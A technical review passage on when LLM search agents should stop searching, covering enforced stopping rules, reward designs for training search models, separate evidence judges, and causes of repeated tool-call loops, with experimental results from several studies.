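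The stopping rule in the prompt was to answer from the model's own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent. The other two models often answered early regardless of what they had found.

Each search or lookup deducted 0.05 points, and a correct answer earned one point. To maximize its score, a model should therefore search only when the expected gain in its chance of being right is more than five percentage points. Searching a broken source doesn't improve that chance, but the three smaller models still mostly stopped only at the deadline and did no better than with the budget alone.

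The running count tested whether the models had lost track of how many useless results they had seen in a row. After each result, the harness showed the model its own judgment and the current count, then asked whether to continue. The models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B was much more accurate, but only because it stopped early regardless of the evidence.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded better to the price. On 200 questions, it averaged 51.8% without help, 56.1% with the rule in words, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the budget and price. That is a strong result for two short additions to a prompt, although part of the lead over the enforced rule came from technical fixes that reduced badly formatted replies in the newer runs. With the price, the model answered almost every question when the source was broken, typically at the seventh action, but when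 it stopped still didn't depend on the evidence.

### The enforced rule

For the enforced rule, the harness kept the count and acted on it:

1. After each result, the harness asked the model on a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful.
2. "Useless" added one to the count, and any other reply reset it to zero.
3. When the count reached five, the harness told the model that searching was unavailable for this turn and asked for a final answer.

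In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues' harness used an instruction to block further searches. The three smaller models obeyed it at 89% to 98% of the points where the harness gave it. A harness built on a commercial API can instead set `tool_choice` to `none`.

The enforced rule raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 6.4 points for the four open models and by 9.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. It usually did little harm when the source recovered within three results or never failed.

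If the source fails from the start, an agent makes fewer searches under the rule of five than under a deadline. With a budget of eight actions, an agent that waits for the deadline makes seven searches and answers at action 8. With a budget of 16, it makes 15 and answers at action 16. Under the rule of five, the agent makes five searches and answers at action 6 with either budget.

If the failure begins later, the rule takes longer to act. When the third result is the first useless one, the fifth useless result in a row is the seventh result overall, so the agent answers at action 8. More generally, if the first useless result is number *f*, and all later results are useless too, then

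answering action = f + 5

For *f* = 4 this gives action 9, which is past a budget of eight actions. The harness therefore also needs a limit on the total number of actions, and it should prompt the model for an answer before that limit ends the attempt.

The results with a doubled budget were close to these calculations. With a stated budget and a broken source, the three smaller models typically answered at action 16 instead of action 8. Their calls per question roughly doubled, from 5.8–7.0 to 12.0–14.4, with no gain in accuracy. Under the enforced rule, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B typically answered at action 6 with both budgets. Qwen2.5-7B typically answered at action 2, before the rule could take effect.

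Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the rule's gains came from good timing by replacing its judgments with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" judgments the same. The random version still produced about three-quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B and half for Llama-3.1-8B, but only a fifth for Qwen3-8B. For some models, much of the benefit therefore came from having to answer before time ran out.

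### The cost of asking for judgments

Asking for a judgment after every result requires extra model calls. Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off by subtracting 0.05 points per call from the share of correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, the stated budget scored

0.464 − 0.05 × 3.85 = 0.272

while the enforced rule, with 4.09 tool calls and 4.01 judgments per question, scored

0.474 − 0.05 × (4.09 + 4.01) = 0.069

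A one-word judgment probably costs much less than a search, so this comparison is hard on the enforced rule. But there are also cheaper ways to get the judgment. In the ReAct format, most of the models already write what they think of each result before acting. A simple program that looked for key phrases in that text worked about as well as a separate question for three of the four open models. Combined with the stated budget, it gave Qwen3-8B the best score of the three:

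0.478 − 0.05 × (3.50 + 0.18) = 0.294

This method didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which usually wrote no judgment. A harness can also judge results without the model. Another program marked a result as useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's main words appeared near the start of the result, and this worked about as well as the models' judgments. That performance may be harder to repeat with a real search engine, whose irrelevant results usually contain the query's words.

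### Other models and questions

Zhang and colleagues defined Δ after seeing some of their results, so they wrote down predictions and then repeated the main tests on 300 new questions. All nineteen tests came out as predicted. After five useless results, Qwen3-8B answered none of 289 questions. The enforced rule raised the four open models' accuracy by 3.0 to 6.1 points.

They also tested the three smaller models on 292 claims from FEVER, a set of statements to mark as supported or refuted. The enforced rule's gains were much larger there, between 12.9 and 20.1 points, mainly because a guess is right half the time. The stated budget did about as well as the enforced rule for two of the three models.

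Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without help, it answered 69 of 100 questions on a permanently broken source. Zhang and colleagues hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared a source that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had been failing for longer. The open models showed a difference of 8 to 19 points on the same measure under the enforced rule, so Sonnet 5 was making meaningful use of the evidence.

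Sonnet 5 still didn't stop reliably. Without enforcement, it used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. Enforcing the rule raised its accuracy on the broken source from 40% to 51%. Its average accuracy over all six patterns rose only from 63.2% to 65.3%, which could be chance with 100 questions.

Turning on reasoning also changed when a model stopped. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions when the source was broken, up from 11% with it off. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47% of the questions before seeing any real result. Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues had trained to search, used up its budget on 45% of the questions when the source was broken.

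The experiment doesn't show how the newest models behave, because GPT-6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 were used only to label text. Sonnet 5's results suggest that stronger models may need less help, so a developer should test a current model without a stopping rule before assuming that it has this problem.

### Leaving one tool for another

An agent with a second search tool can switch to it when the first fails, instead of relying on a broken source or its memory. Zhang and colleagues added a backup tool that always worked, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed from the start, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%. Llama-3.1-8B had done so on only 17%, and its accuracy was 5.0%, compared with 49.7% when the main tool worked.

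The harness can apply the same rule to a single tool. When it disabled the main search after five useless results but left the backup available, accuracy on the broken source rose from 5.0% to 22.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.7% to 47.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy hardly changed for Qwen3-32B, which was already switching to the backup without intervention. For an agent with both a web index and a news index, disabling one failing index is a better first step than ending the search.

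### Where a rule of five could fail

In the main experiment, a question about a musician might bring back a paragraph about a river. Real search results are usually harder to judge, so Zhang and colleagues also tried two kinds of failure that stayed on topic. The tool returned either the irrelevant paragraphs from the question's own collection or the question's own pages with the needed facts removed.

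The models detected these failures less often, labeling 76% to 97% of the results useless. The enforced rule still improved accuracy, but the stated budget usually improved it more. With the facts removed, Qwen3-32B scored 22.7% with neither, 25.3% with the enforced rule and 35.3% with the stated budget. The three smaller models did best with both. The budget covers cases where the model mistakes useless results for progress, so a harness shouldn't rely on the model's judgments alone.

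The number five also depends on how soon a source recovers. Zhang and colleagues chose it using 100 other HotpotQA questions with the same failure patterns. In those patterns, any source that recovered did so within three results. When they tested a source that recovered after five failures, the rule stopped the search just before the first useful result. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 41.0% without the rule to 19.7% with it, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 42.7% to 29.0%.

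On the open web, an agent may need several attempts to find the right name or spelling, so five useless results won't always mean the source has failed. Choosing the best threshold requires trajectories from similar questions. If searches often succeed after six or seven useless results, stopping after five will end too many of them early.

The rule helped partly because HotpotQA asks about facts that the models may remember. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of 284 answers right when the harness stopped it. The scoring treated a wrong answer no worse than no answer, but a user may prefer to hear that the search failed. A model also can't answer from memory when the fictional library's architect died. When the harness ends a search, its final instruction should therefore let the model say it couldn't find the answer.

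## Training a model to stop, or adding a separate judge

The rule of five overrides a model that keeps searching. A developer who can retrain the model can instead reward it for stopping at the right time. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate judge that reads the evidence after each search and decides whether the harness should continue. Most experiments with either approach use small open models, and many start from Search-R1.

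### How Search-R1 learns

Jin and colleagues took their training questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough. A single training attempt goes like this:

1. The harness sends the question with a short prompt, which tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information and allows any number of searches.
2. Whenever the model writes a search, the harness adds the top three Wikipedia passages and lets it continue.
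3. The attempt ends when the model writes an answer or reaches the harness's limit of four actions.
4. An exact match with the reference answer earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Text from attempts that did better than expected becomes more likely, and text from attempts that did worse becomes less likely.

The last step skips the retrieved passages. They are in the same text as the model's own words, so training would otherwise also adjust how likely the model is to write Wikipedia passages that it had only read. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 43.1% exact match on seven sets of questions when training skipped the passages, and 34.3% when it didn't.

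A single retrieval pass with the same model family scored 30.4%, and reinforcement learning without a search tool scored 27.6%. A 14-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 reached 47.9%. These were strong results for small models in March 2025 but are now mainly of historical interest. On HotpotQA alone, the 7B model scored 43.3%, well below Gemini 3 Flash's score with a single retrieval pass in tests by Jenkins and colleagues.

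### A needless search costs nothing

The reward in step 4 depends only on the answer. Suppose the model makes five attempts at the library question. One is correct after two searches, another is correct after four, and three are wrong. GRPO, one of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried, compares each attempt with the average for the group, which is 2/5 = 0.4. Both correct attempts therefore score

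1 − 0.4 = 0.6

above average. The two extra searches don't lower the score at all, so training has no reason to remove them.

Search-R1 searched more as training went on. In one example, the model was asked where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. The first search identified Britney Spears, and the second gave her birthplace as McComb, Mississippi. The model then searched for the location of McComb, Mississippi, although it already had the city and state. Jin and colleagues describe this third search as the model verifying its answer.

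A reward for the answer alone can lead a model to stop searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes this happening in a system of several agents, one of which was being trained to search. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without any search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Nearly every run still ended with an answer.

Other limits in the training setup can also discourage searching. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model and cut off each attempt at 8,192 tokens. An attempt that reached the cap had no answer and received no reward. In the longest run with F1 as the reward, tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, although the reward did not penalize searching. With exact match as the reward, they ended at 6.2.

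The exact-match models also left 22.8% of their attempts at multi-hop questions unfinished, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a small reward for correct formatting. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that such a small model finds the exact answer too rarely to learn much from a reward of 0 or 1. Under that reward, a slightly wrong answer earns no more than an unfinished one. When the models finished, they were most accurate after two searches under all three rewards. But in seven of the nine training runs, the versions that made more calls tended to score higher.

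### Charging only for needless searches

*SAAS* reports that subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every search made the model less accurate than rewarding the answer alone, and that training collapsed at around step 250 because the model also gave up searches it needed. A fixed list of easy questions wouldn't work well either, because the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300.

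SAAS therefore sorts the questions again as training goes on. The model makes eight attempts at each question, four with search and four without, and the results determine the charge:

- If at least two attempts without search are right, the question needs no search. Each search in a correct attempt costs 0.05.
- If every attempt without search fails but at least one with search succeeds, the question needs searching. The correct attempt with the fewest searches sets the allowance, and each search beyond it costs 0.05.
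- In all other cases, searching is free.

For the library question, suppose three correct attempts used two, three and four searches. With an allowance of two searches, their rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0.90. Attempts with wrong answers receive no search penalty, so a model can't raise the reward for a wrong answer by searching less.

The researchers applied the penalty only in a second stage of training, once the model's accuracy had stopped improving. When they applied it from the start, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

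The table compares a reward for the answer alone with the full method, averaged over seven sets of questions. GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100% → 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100% → 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100% → 47.5% |

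For most uses, cutting searches by 43% to 67% is worth a loss of 0.7 to 1.5 points. These are averages, and the loss is larger on harder questions. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B went from 3.02 searches per question to 0.96, and its accuracy dropped from 57.6% to 53.6%, probably because it had learned to skip some useful second searches. On TriviaQA, it went from 2.26 searches to 0.56 with no loss of accuracy.

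*KnowGPO* (2026) checked whether its training method simply shortened every search. On questions that only the KnowGPO agent solved, it averaged 9.83 turns, compared with 11.55 for an agent trained with ordinary GRPO. On questions that neither agent solved, the KnowGPO agent averaged 10.85 turns, so it did search longer when it couldn't find the answer, but only by about one turn. In one trajectory, the GRPO agent had the correct answer, continued for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one.

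### Training against stopping too early

Some training methods instead lead models to search too little. In one example from *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), Search-R1 treated the University of Pennsylvania as a Catholic institution and answered without checking.

Their method adds a review during training. After the model answers, the same model reads the whole trajectory in a fresh context, lists what the question requires and what the evidence covers, and marks the attempt as complete or incomplete. If it is incomplete, the harness returns the review as a user message and the model continues searching. The total reward is

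R = r × 0.8^(n − 1) + 0.5 × a

Here *r* is the reward for the final answer, *n* is the number of reviews, and *a* is the reward for the review itself, which is 1 if the answer is correct afterwards, −0.1 if it was wrong and stays wrong, and −2 if a correct answer becomes wrong. Each review after the first takes a fifth off the reward for the answer, so the model does best if it searches thoroughly before its first answer. After training, the model works without reviews.

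With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.9% on ten benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for a Search-R1 model trained on the same 45,000 questions. On HotpotQA the scores were 61.4% and 48.4%, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30, but only if the answer itself earned some reward. The bonus encourages more calls because keyword search may need many differently worded queries to find the right page. This is the opposite of the penalty in SAAS, but both can make sense. SAAS allowed at most five searches of Wikipedia, whereas a long research task may need dozens, so the choice of reward should depend on which kind of task the agent will face.

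Exact match also discourages abstention, because "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess may be right. *EchoSpec* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method and tested it on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. If the page with Edith Marlowe's dates disappeared, a model trained this way would probably make up a year. The training questions should therefore include some that the model can't answer, with a reward for saying so.

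### Control messages that disappear

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, tried to correct both kinds of stopping error. During training, a controller gives each search a utility score:

utility = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness

Novelty measures how much the result adds to what the model already has, effectiveness measures how much it helps with the question, and ρ sets the balance between them. If several searches in a row score low, the controller inserts the message "Stop searching". If the model tries to answer while recent searches still score high and its confidence in the correct answer is low, the controller prompts it to search once more.

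The controller needs the reference answer for this, so its standard form can work only during training. The messages become rarer as training goes on and stop before the last stage, so that the model learns to work without them. The model at first sees only the title and first sentence of each passage, and it can request the rest.

Average exact match was 9.4 points higher than for the comparable version of Search-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 8.6 points higher with the 3B model. The lead over the best 7B version of Search-R1, which started from a different variant of Qwen2.5, was only 4.8 points. Much of the gain was also unrelated to stopping. Without the stop and continue messages, the 3B model's average fell from 41.1% to 38.0%. Without the guidance on which passages to open, it fell to 36.4%.

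Xiong and colleagues then tested whether the 3B model stopped searching at the right time. On HotpotQA, it scored 40.2% when it decided when to stop. Forcing one more search lowered this to 38.1%, and removing its last search lowered it to 29.4%. On Natural Questions, the same changes lowered the score from 53.3% to 51.8% and 40.1%, respectively. Stopping one search too early lowered the score five to nine times as much as stopping one too late, ignoring the time and compute used by the extra search.

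### What one more search is worth

Searching usually has a downside, and *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) provides numbers for weighing it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering using retrieved text.) Luo ran the published 7B version of Search-R1 on 200 HotpotQA questions and measured how well the model could answer from what it had found after a given number of searches. The last column of the table subtracts 5 points per search.

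| Searches | Exact match | Gain from the last search | Score after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | | 18.5 |
| 1 | 34.0% | 15.5 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 43.0% | 9.0 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 46.0% | 3.0 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 1.0 | 27.0 |

If a search must add at least 5 points of accuracy to be worth making, the agent should stop after two searches, because the second adds 9 points and the third adds only 3. If the threshold is 2 points, it should stop after three. To choose the threshold, a developer can ask how many more correct answers per 100 questions would justify 100 more searches. The gains from the third and fourth searches are uncertain because one point is only two questions here.

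Penalizing each search can also change which of the two stopping errors in the previous experiment is worse. On HotpotQA, forcing an extra search lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and removing the last search lowered it by 10.8. With a penalty of 5 points per search, an extra search lowers the score by 2.1 + 5 = 7.1 points and a missing one lowers it by 10.8 − 5 = 5.8, so stopping one search too late becomes the worse error.

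When Search-R1 decided for itself when to stop, it scored 46.5% with an average of 2.6 searches, only slightly better than the 46.0% it scored with a fixed three searches. The model could already have answered correctly before 143 of its 523 searches. On ten questions, it could have answered correctly earlier but ended up with a wrong answer.

Stopping at the best moment on every question would have raised the score to 51.5%, or saved 131 searches, a quarter of the total, at the same accuracy. No real agent can reliably reach either figure, because both depend on knowing the reference answers. Better stopping could not have raised the score further, because the model had no correct answer at any point on the other 48.5% of questions. Only better queries, documents or reading could have helped with those.

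### A judge for Search-R1

Luo trained a judge to capture some of that gain without changing Search-R1. The judge is Qwen3.5-2B, further trained on 3,009 intermediate states from Search-R1's trajectories on 900 questions. It reads the question and the evidence so far, then outputs JSON with one field for whether the evidence is sufficient and another for what is missing. After one search on the library question, it should mark the evidence as insufficient and list the architect's year of death as missing.

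The harness stops the search and prompts the model for an answer the first time the judge's probability for "sufficient" passes a threshold. Luo chose the threshold on 100 separate questions so that at least 90% of the judge's "stop" decisions would be correct.

On 800 new questions, the judge reduced searches by 3.70%, from 2,081 to 2,004. Exact match fell by 0.625 percentage points, from 44.875% to 44.25%, because six correct answers became wrong and one wrong answer became correct. The loss was within the two-point limit Luo had set before the test, but the reduction in searches was also very small.

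The judge ended 69 searches early, and 27 of these stops (39%) were unsafe, meaning that the model couldn't yet give the reference answer. The threshold was supposed to allow only 10%, but it was based on just 11 "stop" decisions, too few to estimate an error rate. The loss in exact match stayed small partly because Search-R1 would have got some of the questions with unsafe stops wrong anyway. The judge was also very cautious. On 294 questions, Search-R1 made a search when it could already have answered correctly, and the judge stopped early and safely on only 42 of them.

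### Why a better classifier can give a worse agent

An earlier version of the judge learned only to label the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. It was better at ranking states by how ready they were for an answer, scoring 0.828 instead of 0.732 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the harness followed its decisions, the average number of searches fell from 2.64 to 1.43 and exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%.

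The ranking score counts every state separately, but a run ends at the first "stop". A judge that wrongly continues can still stop after the next search, but once it wrongly stops, the harness never uses its later judgments.

Suppose a judge makes the right decision 90% of the time when evidence is missing, and a question needs three searches. The judge could stop too early before the first search, after the first or after the second. If its errors are independent, the chance of reaching the third search is

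0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

so 27% of runs end too early. The threshold matters as well, since a judge can rank the states well and still say "stop" too readily.

Having the judge list the missing information reduced its wrong "stop" decisions from 99 to 24, and exact match recovered to 35.5%. Choosing a judge by its score on individual judgments can lead to the wrong choice, so comparisons should run the whole agent with each judge and count the wrong early stops.

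### Checking every step of the question

A judge can also check the evidence against a list. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, use one model to write the list and another to check it:

1. Before the search, a small model reads the question and writes a claim for each fact that the agent has to find. For the library question, these would be who designed the building and when that person died.
2. After each search, the judge compares every new sentence with each claim and labels it as a match, a partial match or no match.
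3. The harness keeps the best label so far for each claim.
4. When every claim has a match, the harness stops the search and asks for an answer.

In the library example, the first result matches only the first claim, so the agent continues. The second result gives Marlowe's dates, and the agent stops. A rule that stopped at any match would have ended the search before the agent found a date.

Roh and Han tested this with Self-Ask, an agent that breaks a question into smaller ones. They used HotpotQA and two other sets of multi-hop questions, with up to eight rounds per question. The agent searched a small collection of paragraphs that always included the right ones.

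| Result | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B agent: rounds saved, claims written by a model | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 3B agent: rounds saved, claims taken from the benchmark's notes | 45% | 37% | 20% |
| 7B agent: questions where it stopped with a claim unmatched | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| 7B agent: points gained by continuing, claims written by a model | 7.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The 3B agent used all its rounds on 78% to 88% of the questions, so it had many rounds to save. With claims written by a model, exact match changed by no more than 0.3 points. The second row shows how much more the method could save with better claims, but that result relies on notes that don't exist for a user's question.

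**The 7B agent had the opposite problem.** It almost always stopped on its own, and on more than half of the questions it did so before its evidence covered every claim. Some claims may have gone unmatched because they were badly written or the judge missed a match, so Roh and Han tested whether the agent had stopped too early by making it continue on those questions. Continuing until the judge's stopping point raised exact match from 16.2% to 32.3% on the 511 HotpotQA questions in this group. Using all eight rounds took more searches and gave 31.1%.

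The gain came mostly from questions where the extra searches found the missing evidence. Those improved by 26.2 points, and the rest by 2.7. This is fairly strong evidence that the 7B agent was stopping too soon, at least in a collection that always contained the right paragraph.

When the agent searched all of Wikipedia, the judge found a match for every claim on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6% in the small collection, even with claims from the benchmark's notes. The agent saved only 4% of its rounds. Exact match was 39.1% on those fully matched questions, compared with 10.9% on all questions. On the open web, a full set of matches may therefore be more useful as a sign that an answer is reliable than as a way to save searches.

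### Cost and transfer

| Approach | Work beforehand | Extra work per question | Use with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS | Reinforcement learning, half of it without search | None | Train the new model |
| Adaptive Information Control | Reinforcement learning with a controller | None from the controller | Train the new model |
| Luo's judge | Fine-tuning a 2B model on the agent's trajectories | A judgment before each further search | Untested |
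| HALT | Fine-tuning a 3B model on labeled sentences | Writing the claims, then checking each new sentence | Worked on a larger model in the same agent |

Training takes a lot of computing up front. Jin and colleagues used eight H100 processors, while a full run for the 0.8B model of Jayadas and colleagues cost $120 to $140 in rented computing. Afterwards, the model needs no help to answer questions, and if it searches less, each question takes less computing. The training also carries over to other questions. The models in *SAAS* were trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, yet they searched less on all five other question sets too. But the training changes only one model's weights, so a developer who moves to a new model has to repeat it.

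Luo's judge, by contrast, assesses the evidence each time Search-R1 is about to search again, making roughly 2,000 judgments to save 77 searches. Luo didn't measure the computation these judgments take, so the agent as a whole may use more than before. For HALT, Roh and Han measured the total time on 100 HotpotQA questions. With claims written by a model, the time fell from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds per question. The number of tokens processed rose by 5,000 to 8,500 per question because the judge reads so many sentences, but processing input is much faster than generating text.

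Evidence is mixed on whether a judge trained for one agent works with another. HALT's judge was trained only on HotpotQA, but it labeled sentences from 2WikiMultihopQA just as accurately and worked with the 7B agent without further training. However, the two agents were similar, since both were Self-Ask with Qwen2.5 models. Luo also tried SIM-RAG's published judge on Search-R1. On 200 questions, the judge turned eight correct answers into wrong ones and corrected none.

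A developer who uses a commercial model through an API usually can't change the reward it is trained on, but can still add a separate judge or set a fixed limit on searches. With Search-R1, a limit of three searches scored within half a point of letting the model decide when to stop, and it needed no second model. A judge is therefore worth paying for only if it beats the best fixed limit on the same questions.

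## Repeated and endless tool calls

An agent in a loop keeps making tool calls that return only what it already has. Some loops continue until a limit or a person stops them. Looping differs from over-search, in which the queries can vary and each find something new.

### Four kinds of loop

The simplest loop is the same call with the same result:

```text
search("Edith Marlowe architect died")  → no results
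search("Edith Marlowe architect died")  → no results
search("Edith Marlowe architect died")  → no results
```

An agent can also reword its query and get the same pages in a different order:

```text
search("Edith Marlowe architect died")           → pages A, B, C
search("Edith Marlowe architect year of death")  → pages B, A, C
search("when did architect Edith Marlowe die")   → pages A, C, B
```

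In a cycle, each call differs from the one before it, but the agent ends up back where it started. Here `open` is a second tool that fetches a page:

```text
search("Edith Marlowe")        → page A
open(page A)                   → names the Tarn Street Library
search("Tarn Street Library")  → page D
open(page D)                   → names Edith Marlowe
search("Edith Marlowe")        → page A
```

Sometimes the harness is at fault. Suppose it requests a new reply whenever it can't parse a call, with no limit on the number of requests:

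```text
reply 1: call breaks off after "Edith"  → harness asks again
reply 2: call breaks off after "Edith"  → harness asks again
reply 3: call breaks off after "Edith"  → harness asks again
```

A sensible retry can look much like the first of these traces:

```text
search("Edith Marlowe architect died")  → timed out
search("Edith Marlowe architect died")  → pages A, B, C
```

The two calls are identical, but the second one brought new information. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a call as looping only if the agent has made the same call before and received the same result. Under that rule, a second timeout counts as a loop, even though a third try might well succeed. A harness should allow a few retries after a temporary fault, preferably with a pause between them.

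### Why agents repeat calls

One cause is that the agent loses the record of what it has done. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that need long series of tool calls. With its full history in the context, the model looped in 29.0% of runs. When the harness summarised earlier rounds to keep the history under about 4,000 tokens, the model looped in 57.3% of runs.

They then took 300 of these shortened histories and sampled the model's next call eight times from two versions of each. The model repeated the latest call 3.3% of the time when the history included that call and its result, and 48.8% of the time when it didn't.

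Keeping a record doesn't solve the problem, though. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Summaries that listed past actions led to loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, about as many as ordinary summaries.

Runs with loops also fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so the loops themselves may cause fewer failures than these rates suggest. *DeLoop* supports this with a training experiment that used each looping call as a bad example and the first different, non-looping call later in the same run as a good one. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five, but the success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B's success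 rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Reworded queries are harder to blame on the model alone, because a search engine doesn't track which pages the agent has already seen and can return them again. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,482 trajectories from a search agent that received ten results per query. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth on. More than half of the pages the agent had opened appeared again in later results, often at the top.

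*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million real search requests by agents, found that about a third of the moves in fact-seeking sessions were identical or nearly identical queries. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.83) between an agent's share of such queries and its accuracy, but it compared only a few agents.

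### Planning one call at a time or all at once

The usual loop asks the model for its next call after every result, which gives it many chances to repeat itself. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared this with a full plan. The model writes all its calls before the harness runs any of them, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet:

```text
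$0 = search("Who designed the Tarn Street Library?")
$1 = search("When did $0 die?")
```

The harness then runs the plan, and the model writes a new one for the remaining steps only if a call fails. Four models were tested with both methods on GrailQA, a set of questions about a structured database of facts, and on HotpotQA questions, some combined into groups of up to five. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model made the same call more than once.

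| Model | GrailQA, full plan | GrailQA, step by step | HotpotQA, full plan | HotpotQA, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.9% | 29.3% | 5.9% | 45.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash repeated calls far more often when it planned step by step than when it had a full plan. The gap grew when the HotpotQA search tool retrieved one document instead of ten, which made more searches fail. Gemini then repeated a call in 66.9% of tasks with step-by-step planning and in 13.9% with a full plan. In one of these tasks, a search for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger failed, and Gemini sent the identical search again when planning step by step. With a full plan, it moved on to the other director in the question and reworded the query.

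Otani and colleagues suggest that writing out all the remaining steps leads the model to reconsider its strategy instead of retrying the last one. That is plausible, but GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B hardly ever repeated a call with either method, so step-by-step planning doesn't cause loops by itself. The models in the experiment wrote calls as ordinary JSON text instead of using each provider's native tool calling, so Gemini's rates may differ in a commercial harness.

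On HotpotQA, step-by-step planning used 1.4 to 1.9 times as many input tokens as full plans. Which approach was more accurate depended on the model. Gemini scored 84.5% on GrailQA with a full plan and 69.1% step by step, while Qwen3-235B scored 51.7% on HotpotQA with a full plan and 61.5% step by step.

A model that plans all its calls in advance can't read one result before choosing the next call. The library plan works only if the first search returns just a name, as the search tool in this experiment did, and not a list of extracts. The plan also has no step for handling two people called Edith Marlowe. If the second search returns the novelist's dates, the call counts as a success and the harness does not request a new plan. Full plans suit questions whose steps are clear from the wording. Otani and colleagues themselves expect step-by-step planning to remain better for exploratory work.

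### Do fewer calls give better answers?

Weak agents often make many calls. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) tested models on 259 scientific problems with tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%.

The comparison doesn't show that Qwen would do better with fewer calls, because GPT-5 is a much stronger model even without tools. Without them, GPT-5 solved 32.3% of the tasks and Qwen solved 18.4%. That 13.9-point gap is more than three-quarters of the 17.9-point gap with tools. Removing the tools also lowered the scores of 17 of the 19 models, so making no calls at all was usually worse. And an agent that is stuck makes more calls because it hasn't found the answer, so more calls would accompany lower scores even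 if the extra calls did no harm.

The correlation between calls and success was only −0.18, so the number of calls accounts for about 3% of the variation in success. The models' behavior after an error is more informative. Across 6,617 errors, they typically corrected the arguments in 6.6% of cases and changed their approach in 15.3%. Shen and colleagues found that the weaker models tended to fall into loops after an error.

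### Training against redundant calls

A better test keeps the model the same and removes some of its calls. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, did this in November 2026 with three sizes of Qwen3.5. They began by examining 221 trajectories on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. A judge model decided that 68% of the calls were unnecessary, and 183 of the trajectories contained at least one such call. The problems fell into three groups:

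| Problem | Example | Share of the 183 trajectories | Wrong answers in those trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call that adds nothing | Confirming Marlowe's dates again after they are already clear | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | Nearly the same query, nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Unused evidence | Searching elsewhere when a useful link has already appeared | 41.5% | 73.7% |

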